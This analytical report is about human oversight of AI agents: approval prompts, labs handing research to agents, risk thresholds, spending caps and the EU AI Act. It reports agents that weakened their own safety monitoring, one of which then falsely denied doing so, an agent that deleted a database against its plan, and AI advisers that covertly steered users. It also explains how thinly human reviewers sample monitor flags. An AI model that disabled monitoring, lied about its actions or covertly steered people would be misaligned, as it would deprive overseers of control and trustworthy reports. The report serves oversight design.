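A more promising reply is that people should stop approving routine commands and instead review plans and irreversible steps. A plan can show the purpose of fifty commands at once, while changing course is still easy. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. In an interview study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers did little monitoring while their agents worked, but did much of their oversight by configuring the agent beforehand and reviewing its output afterwards.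 Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with this reply. Their remedies include limiting what an agent may do without approval, reviewing related changes in batches and requiring explicit verification before consequential steps.

But an agent may not carry out a good plan well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Lemkin could have approved an excellent plan and still lost his database when the agent departed from it. People reject many plans, but that does not show that they notice danger in them. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan instead of a prompt.

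Asking only about irreversible steps should reduce fatigue, because users see fewer prompts. This may not be enough, since testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompts also have to make people think. Before deleting a database, for instance, the user could be required to type its name and the number of records in it, much as a trader could be required to type the total value of an order. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, and planting known errors as a test. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI.

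If an agent asks permission only after it has taken an irreversible action, "the interaction is notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). The program must therefore identify irreversible steps beforehand, and whether a step is irreversible depends on the organisation as much as on the command. A deleted database can be restored if a recent backup works, as Lemkin discovered, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has already read.

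*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes some companies that already make such distinctions. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews comments on colleagues' work before the agent sends them. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen set the check not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, said that users are ultimately "still responsible for what happens." He leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand.

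Anthropic gives the same advice about high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice depends on the engineer remembering to switch modes and paying closer attention than the testers did. An administrator can guard against forgetting by setting an ask rule for commands that change live systems. The program then stops to ask a person even if the engineer has left the session in auto mode.

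## AI companies: who accepts the risk when agents do the research

A coding agent that damages a live system mostly harms the company running it and that company's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also use such agents to develop their next AI models, where a mistake could affect many more people. An agent with the wrong goals might pass them on to its successor or falsify the tests that should reveal them, and the company could then release a dangerous model without knowing it.

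In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026) call the gradual transfer of AI research to agents "handoff". They fear that competition will drive this transfer until nobody directs, reviews or approves the research. They distinguish between handing over the work, its review, and the decisions.

### How much agents already do

When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company merges into its codebase. Lines of code are a poor measure of who does the thinking, since an agent may write thousands of them to carry out one person's idea. A more useful measure is the share of work that Claude leads, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put at 26 per cent of the company's AI research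 and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

People are even less involved in review. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work at any one time, and its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week. Staff read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, according to the company's August 2026 risk report. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read at most 0.0001 per cent of all agent activity.

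Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before anyone reads them, and the usefulness of the human review depends almost entirely on how well the software filters. Suppose 100 of a week's flags concern serious misbehaviour and people read 50 transcripts. If those 50 were picked at random, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of including any serious case. A perfect filter would pick only serious cases, but 50 would still go unread. Anthropic stated that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or of the human review.

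Even a correct flag takes time to act on. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden surge in flags would cause longer delays. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000 flagged transcripts, although a company would presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

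People still make most of the decisions, including setting the general direction of research and approving large training runs and releases. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except choose the direction. Anthropic has also reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast, so each remaining human step holds up more work as the agents improve.

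### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Each company sets its own risk tolerance in a published safety framework. The framework names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and states the precautions the company will take when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The senior people who apply these policies include chief executives, chief scientists, members of safety committees and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release.

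The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it must state and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, and must send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires similar safety documents.

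None of these rules sets a numerical level of acceptable risk. California law requires a company to follow its own framework but does little to stop it from writing a lenient one. The rules also largely omit handoff, according to Pistillo and colleagues, though a California agency recommended in November 2026 requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Governments have few special powers to intervene. Two bills introduced in Congress in July would let the commerce secretary or the homeland security secretary issue emergency orders.

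### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In practice, the company has asked whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and described this as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read this version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

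METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's benchmark results, computing power, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed around 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

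The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work.

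The policy's threshold also concerns only progress attributable to AI. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.44 at the two ends of the interval. The data are therefore too uncertain to show whether AI alone had doubled the pace, and somebody has to decide what to do without knowing.

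In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the spring, METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on the February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its size and wording, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Anthropic was probably right both times, but its published case would not have been enough to show it.

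On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the danger may grow faster than anyone can measure it. But a threshold restrains a company only if crossing it has consequences, and these were still unclear. In an earlier version of the filing, dated 2 November, the company said it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" but did not specify which.

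### When the party that gains sets the limit

A company that sets its own risk limit is likely to ignore some of the possible harm. Suppose a new model would earn its developer 10 billion dollars, while a catastrophe would cost the world 10 trillion. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, say 1 trillion. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it should release the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. If nobody else gained from the model, the right limit for the world would be 0.1 per cent.

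But other people also benefit from AI models. If those benefits were worth 40 billion dollars, the world's limit would rise to 0.5 per cent, and at 90 billion it would equal the developer's. A company's own limit is therefore not necessarily too loose, but outsiders need to see the evidence behind it to judge. At Anthropic, they could see only part of that evidence. The company had the right to remove confidential information from METR's findings and redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on how much computing power goes to safety was also dropped partway through the assessment.

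The companies have a serious case for setting limits themselves, because they know their models best and a legislature would struggle to write a threshold that still made sense a year later. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other developers. And a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

Common limits would partly address that last worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each company adopt the same limits on how powerful its models may become, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One measure for such limits is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing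 the company's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

Some evidence suggests that companies will disclose awkward facts. Anthropic invited METR in, allowed it to publish an estimate that contradicted the August report, and then declared that Anthropic had met its own threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. The article also reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so for now, if a company doesn't set its own limit,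 there may in practice be none.

These arguments support letting companies propose thresholds and supply the data. They are much weaker reasons to let a company judge whether it has crossed a threshold, particularly when its central estimate is just below it. A regulator or an outside evaluator could judge this from the unredacted evidence and publish only the result, to protect the company's secrets. How much risk is acceptable is a political question, and Britain's law on self-driving cars shows that a parliament can approve such a standard without designing the technology.

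### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

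A person who tells an agent to finish a job has not agreed to let it switch off the alarms. A human colleague would usually understand this without being told, but these agents did not treat it as a bound, and they had enough access to switch the alarms off. An explicit rule would help if an agent had misunderstood its task. Removing its access, as with Replit's live database, is safer because it also works against an agent that is trying to avoid monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging "simple ways to disable monitoring", so this weakness is not limited to OpenAI.

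### Experts who adopted an agent's view

Leaving a decision to a person achieves less if that person adopts an agent's opinion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) describes an experiment on how often experts do this. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin give the full account in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

In the experiment, 50 people who specialise in working out causes from data each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the programme to every farm or end it. Along the way, they had to make four choices on which experts could reasonably differ, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent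 had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent 86 per cent of the time. They would have agreed with it half the time by chance, so the agent's preference seems to have decided about 72 per cent of the choices (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86). Analysts who had already taken a position were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

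Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86 per cent as a warning about people who approve an agent's proposals. But the agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, the choice most like such an approval. It shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The influence may have come earlier. The agent's preferences on the four analytical choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. If agents chose which risks to measure and how, an officer who thinks hard about whether to release a model could therefore still be following them, and they would have much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

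The experiment has other limits. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent was not making a mistake, and may reasonably have saved effort on a choice that seemed unimportant. The cooperative was fictional, so a bad recommendation would have harmed nobody. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. The agent also improved the work in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 6 per cent with AI and 55 per cent without.

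Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, which tested whether people notice bad advice. In it, 233 people rated options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers secretly promoted a worse option and moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants, depending on the adviser and the type of decision, still called these advisers helpful. The participants were not experts judging work in their own field, and expertise may offer some protection. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while the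 experts more often worked more slowly to examine what the agent had done.

An agent can be made to leave more of the judgement to its user. The paper on the farming experiment suggests that the agent present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) recommends instructing the agent to point out each judgement call it makes and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. A company could require the same of any agent that prepares a safety assessment. These measures would work for an honest agent with a preference, but an agent trying to mislead its users could present a weak case for the option it opposed.

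### Reserved decisions and planted flaws

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise. Their candidates include starting an expensive training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and pausing or retiring a model. Companies would also have to report any case where an agent made one of these decisions. It is still unclear which decisions the large developers would refuse to delegate however capable their agents become.

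Such a list would slow the work only slightly, because these decisions are few compared with the millions of steps that agents take every week. But it would be easier to evade than it looks. Agents that choose hundreds of small experiments could in effect determine which model the company trains next, leaving the chief scientist to approve the only option anyone has prepared. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also propose tracking how much computing power agents may use at their own discretion. A cap on that amount would bound the small decisions, much as a daily ceiling stops a refund program from making too many small payments.

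A company could test whether approvers use their own judgement by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. American airport security already adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the examiners already know. Apollo has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human approvers.

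An officer who makes a few large decisions should suffer less from approval fatigue than a programmer who answers prompts all day, but there are also fewer chances to test the officer. If an officer rejected all five planted proposals in a year, the true catch rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Simulated decisions based on past releases would provide more data. Transcript reviewers are easier to test, since planting two cases among the 50 transcripts reviewed each week would give about a hundred results a year.

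The test's designers also need to count the sound proposals the officer wrongly rejects, since rejecting everything would otherwise earn a perfect score. They would have to make the flaws as subtle as those a capable agent might produce. The officer would probably do worse in real work than on the test, because people who suspect a test tend to look harder than usual.

A company that ran this test on its own executives would have a reason to make it easy. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and these evaluators would be better placed to design the flawed proposals. They would also need the right to publish the share of flawed proposals that the officers caught. Publishing that figure would not help a competitor build a better model.

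## Company-wide rules on which decisions AI may take

Many firms use AI agents to answer customers, reconcile accounts or order supplies, and staff often start using them before anyone has decided what the agents may do. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One worked in a national ministry where 94 per cent of staff used generative AI daily while the policies on it were unfinished.

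A firm's rules usually start from its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take to reach its goals. Boards tend to state this in general terms, such as "a low appetite for operational losses", so someone has to turn it into figures that software can enforce.

### From a board's statement to a spending cap

Suppose a manufacturer with an annual profit of 12 million dollars wants an agent to order parts and office supplies. Its board has a low appetite for losses from operating errors. It defines "low" as at most 600,000 dollars across the whole firm in an average year, and at most 250,000 dollars from any single incident.

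| Role | Responsibility | Decision or task in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Board | States the risk appetite for the whole firm | 600,000 dollars a year, 250,000 per incident |
| Executive owner (finance director) | Accepts the risk of this agent and answers for it | An expected loss of up to 60,000 dollars a year |
| Risk department | Checks the estimates and adds up the risk of all systems | Tests the agent's error rate |
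| System owner (head of purchasing) | Proposes limits and keeps the agent within them | 5,000 dollars per order, 100,000 a day |
| Operator (purchasing officer) | Decides escalated orders and can stop the agent | Approves, changes or rejects each one |
| Auditor | Checks the others' work and reports to the board | Compares orders with limits and tests the off switch |

The agent would place 24,000 orders a year, averaging 500 dollars each. In a trial, 1 per cent of its orders were wrong, and the firm lost 40 per cent of the value of each wrong order in return fees and scrap. The expected loss is 48,000 dollars a year (24,000 × 0.01 × 500 × 0.4), which is within the finance director's limit.

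The daily cap of 100,000 dollars, about twice what the agent would spend on a normal working day, protects against a sudden fault. But if a fault began on the Friday of a long weekend and nobody checked until Tuesday, the agent could spend 400,000 dollars on useless stock. A safe cap depends on how often somebody checks, so the head of purchasing has to lower it or stop the agent from ordering on days when nobody is on duty.

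The agent escalates any order that costs more than 5,000 dollars, goes to a new supplier, is priced more than 15 per cent above the last one, or follows a change in a supplier's bank details. The ordering software enforces these conditions, as an administrator's settings do for a coding agent. It also adds up each week's orders by supplier, so the agent can't avoid escalation by splitting an 8,000-dollar purchase into two of 4,000.

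Only the finance director can raise the cap, and any temporary increase expires after 30 days. Suppose the head of purchasing wants a permanent cap of 10,000 dollars because the purchasing officer has to review 20 orders a month that fall between the current cap and that amount. These orders average 7,000 dollars. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, accepting them without review would add about 6,700 dollars to the expected annual loss, and the total would stay below the limit of 60,000 dollars. If 3 per cent are wrong, it would add about 20,200 dollars and the total would exceed the limit.

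The officer's corrections are the best evidence of which rate is right, but they accumulate slowly. In three months the officer would see 60 such orders and find perhaps one or two errors, whichever rate is right. The finance director should wait for more evidence or test the agent on old orders.

The risk department also has to consider all the firm's agents together. Fifty agents with an allowance of 60,000 dollars each have allowances that add up to five times the board's annual limit. If they all run on the same model, a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day, so the department needs a limit for that event too.

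### What the published schemes settle

No published scheme would give the manufacturer its dollar figures. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not prescribe a risk tolerance, because how much risk is acceptable depends on how the AI is used and on the organisation's circumstances.

Several schemes help with other parts of the decision. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from a business research centre, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from a Singapore government agency for firms that deploy agents. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on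 14 September 2026.

| Scheme | What it settles | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| MIT CISR's matrix | Whether people or AI should lead on each type of decision | Where low risk ends and high risk begins |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | What the user does at each level of autonomy | Which level to choose, and who chooses it |
| Singapore's framework | Which kinds of action need approval, and how to audit the approvers | The amounts that trigger approval and the risk that remains acceptable |
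| Microsoft's draft code | How Microsoft's models should behave when a rule blocks a task | The firm's own rules |

In MIT CISR's matrix, a decision is ambiguous if the data allow several reasonable answers, and risky if a mistake is costly or hard to reverse. For the manufacturer, reordering printer paper is neither, so the agent can do it alone. Signing a three-year contract with a single supplier is both, so people should lead. Ordering a specified part that the production line cannot run without is unambiguous but risky, so the agent can act within strict limits while a person handles exceptions. A 300-dollar part can stop the whole line, but its price would not trigger the spending cap, so the manufacturer should add critical parts to its escalation conditions.

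The briefing's main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty agents. One NZ puts no agent into use without a named business owner. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer. The company's leaders also decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price. Testing can't prove that a language model will never make a mistake, but a company can come close to this standard if its billing system supplies every price and the agent can't alter it.

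MIT CISR based the matrix on about thirty interviews with executives at nine companies and did not compare firms that used it with firms that didn't. The matrix is a sensible way to organise a discussion, but nobody has shown that it reduces losses.

Feng and colleagues' levels work best when applied to kinds of action, because one agent can be at several levels. The purchasing officer is an approver for a 6,000-dollar order and an observer for a 600-dollar one. Their framework also lists problems that designers still have to solve. One is how to prevent "meaningless approvals" by approvers. Another is what happens after somebody uses the emergency off switch, which is an observer's only means of intervening. Switching off the manufacturer's agent would not cancel orders that suppliers had already accepted, so somebody would need a list of those orders and the authority to cancel them.

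Singapore's framework gives the most practical detail. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and that these actions be refused by default when the approver can't be reached. Users generally should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA also suggests tracking how often and how quickly people decide, because a low rate of overrides may indicate rubber-stamping. But as with coding agents' permission prompts, a low rate may only mean that most requests are sound.

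IMDA groups board members, executives and department heads together as "key decision makers". A firm that copied this list would still have to decide which of them accepts the risk of a particular agent.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos made such distinctions by scoring each type of request to its IT help desk on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

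The third question is especially useful because it stops a firm from relying on a reviewer who has no time. But Dayos puts access requests in the fully automated group because it considers them reversible. A company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't recover a confidential file that has already been copied, so requests for access to sensitive files belong in the group that needs an engineer's approval.

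Microsoft's draft code of conduct applies to the model that an agent runs on. The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

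A purchasing agent that followed the code would report that it could not place an 8,000-dollar order rather than split it to stay under the cap, even if the firm had forgotten to prohibit splitting. This would be a valuable second safeguard, but the ordering software should still enforce the cap, because Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and training may not work perfectly.

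It would be a mistake to rank these arrangements from less to more advanced. Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an agent's authority should match the oversight and testing behind it, because too much authority creates danger and too much oversight slows harmless work.

### What EU law requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the firm that develops a system and the firm that uses it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked its job applicants would.

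Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

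Each duty depends on the other. Even a skilled recruiter can't oversee a program that gives no information about how it ranked applicants, and a well-designed display is little use to a recruiter who has four hundred applications to check in an hour. The recruiter also needs to see some of the low-ranked applicants, because a good candidate whom the program wrongly ranked low won't be on the list of finalists.

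These articles do not require a person to approve every decision, although the GDPR separately restricts some decisions based solely on automated processing. They also do not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. Article 9 requires the developer to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk.

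The duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. An employer that starts now has about a year to find out whether its recruiters can do what Article 26 will require of them.

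### Whether a reviewer improves the result

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). People working with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. The first result casts doubt on many firms' assumption that adding a person to an AI system makes its decisions better.

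Both results matter because a firm can truthfully report that AI improved its staff's work even when a different arrangement would have done better. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, also distinguishes improving on unaided people from improving on the strongest available arrangement.

When AI alone did better than people alone, adding people tended to make the results worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When people alone did better, the combination tended to beat both. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

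The manufacturer's orders show how a careful reviewer can do harm. The agent makes 240 mistakes in 24,000 orders. If the purchasing officer reviewed every order, caught 60 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly changed 1 per cent of the sound orders, they would correct 144 mistakes and introduce about 238. The total would rise from 240 to 334.

In general, if a share p of the agent's decisions are wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share k of those and spoils a share s of the sound ones, review reduces the number of errors only when:

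pk > (1 − p)s

If p is 1 per cent and k is 60 per cent, the officer must spoil fewer than about 0.6 per cent of sound orders to pass the test. The test is much easier to pass where the agent makes more mistakes. If 10 per cent of its orders from new suppliers are wrong, the same officer would correct 60 mistakes in every thousand of those orders and introduce nine.

The meta-analysis covers studies published between 2020 and mid-2023, before firms had today's agents. It also provides little evidence about arrangements like the manufacturer's, because in nearly all the experiments the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision on every case. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Results were better when people and AI created something together, such as a piece of writing, but only about a tenth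 of the results came from such tasks.

Later studies fit the pattern but leave some gaps. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using AI did better than pairs of radiologists without it, but the trial did not test AI alone. Human testers added almost nothing to Anthropic's automated check on coding agents, though that experiment did not count how many harmless commands the testers would have refused.

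One remedy is to give reviewers better information, but the kind of information matters. IMDA recommends including details such as a confidence score in requests for approval. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to how well the people and the AI performed together.

Hill suggests that approvers may also be missing the conditions attached to a recommendation. Suppose the agent finds that a supplier is cheapest if the firm orders before March. An analyst repeats the finding, a manager shortens it to "cheapest supplier", and the finance director approves the contract in April. Nobody made an obvious error, but the decision no longer had good grounds. Hill calls this loss of conditions "qualification attrition". No experiment supports the theory, but a firm can easily guard against the problem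 by requiring every escalated decision to state the assumptions that, if false, would change the recommendation.

### What people want to delegate

A firm may have reasons other than accuracy to involve a person. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine tasks from a set of 45 by how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. The average was 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Respondents also disagreed sharply. In personal finance, for example, 19 per cent of the answers were "none" and 17 per cent were "the entire amount".

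Respondents trusted a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and trusted an AI alone less (3.02). One wanted an agent to act autonomously but added, "I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for this kind of limited autonomy. But respondents explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8 per cent of the written answers. That figure may be too low, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and did not mention approval.

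The survey is a weak guide to what a firm's customers or staff would want, because the respondents knew more about AI than most people and were mainly judging its help with their own affairs. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study of 844 work tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

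Given these preferences and the meta-analysis, it is tempting for firms to announce that a person reviews every decision, because this can win people's trust even if the reviews make the decisions no better. Ben Green's objection to nominal oversight in public agencies also applies to such reviews. A rejected job applicant may gain more from a recruiter who will reopen the case and consider new facts than from one who has already approved a thousand rankings.

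Every agent should have a named owner and somebody who can stop it, but it should not automatically have a reviewer for each decision. The manufacturer could have its purchasing officer review all orders for the first three months and record the mistakes that review corrected and the good orders it made worse, weighted by cost. It could then continue review only for the kinds of order where review saves more than it costs, and have the officer use some of the remaining time to check a random sample of the rest.
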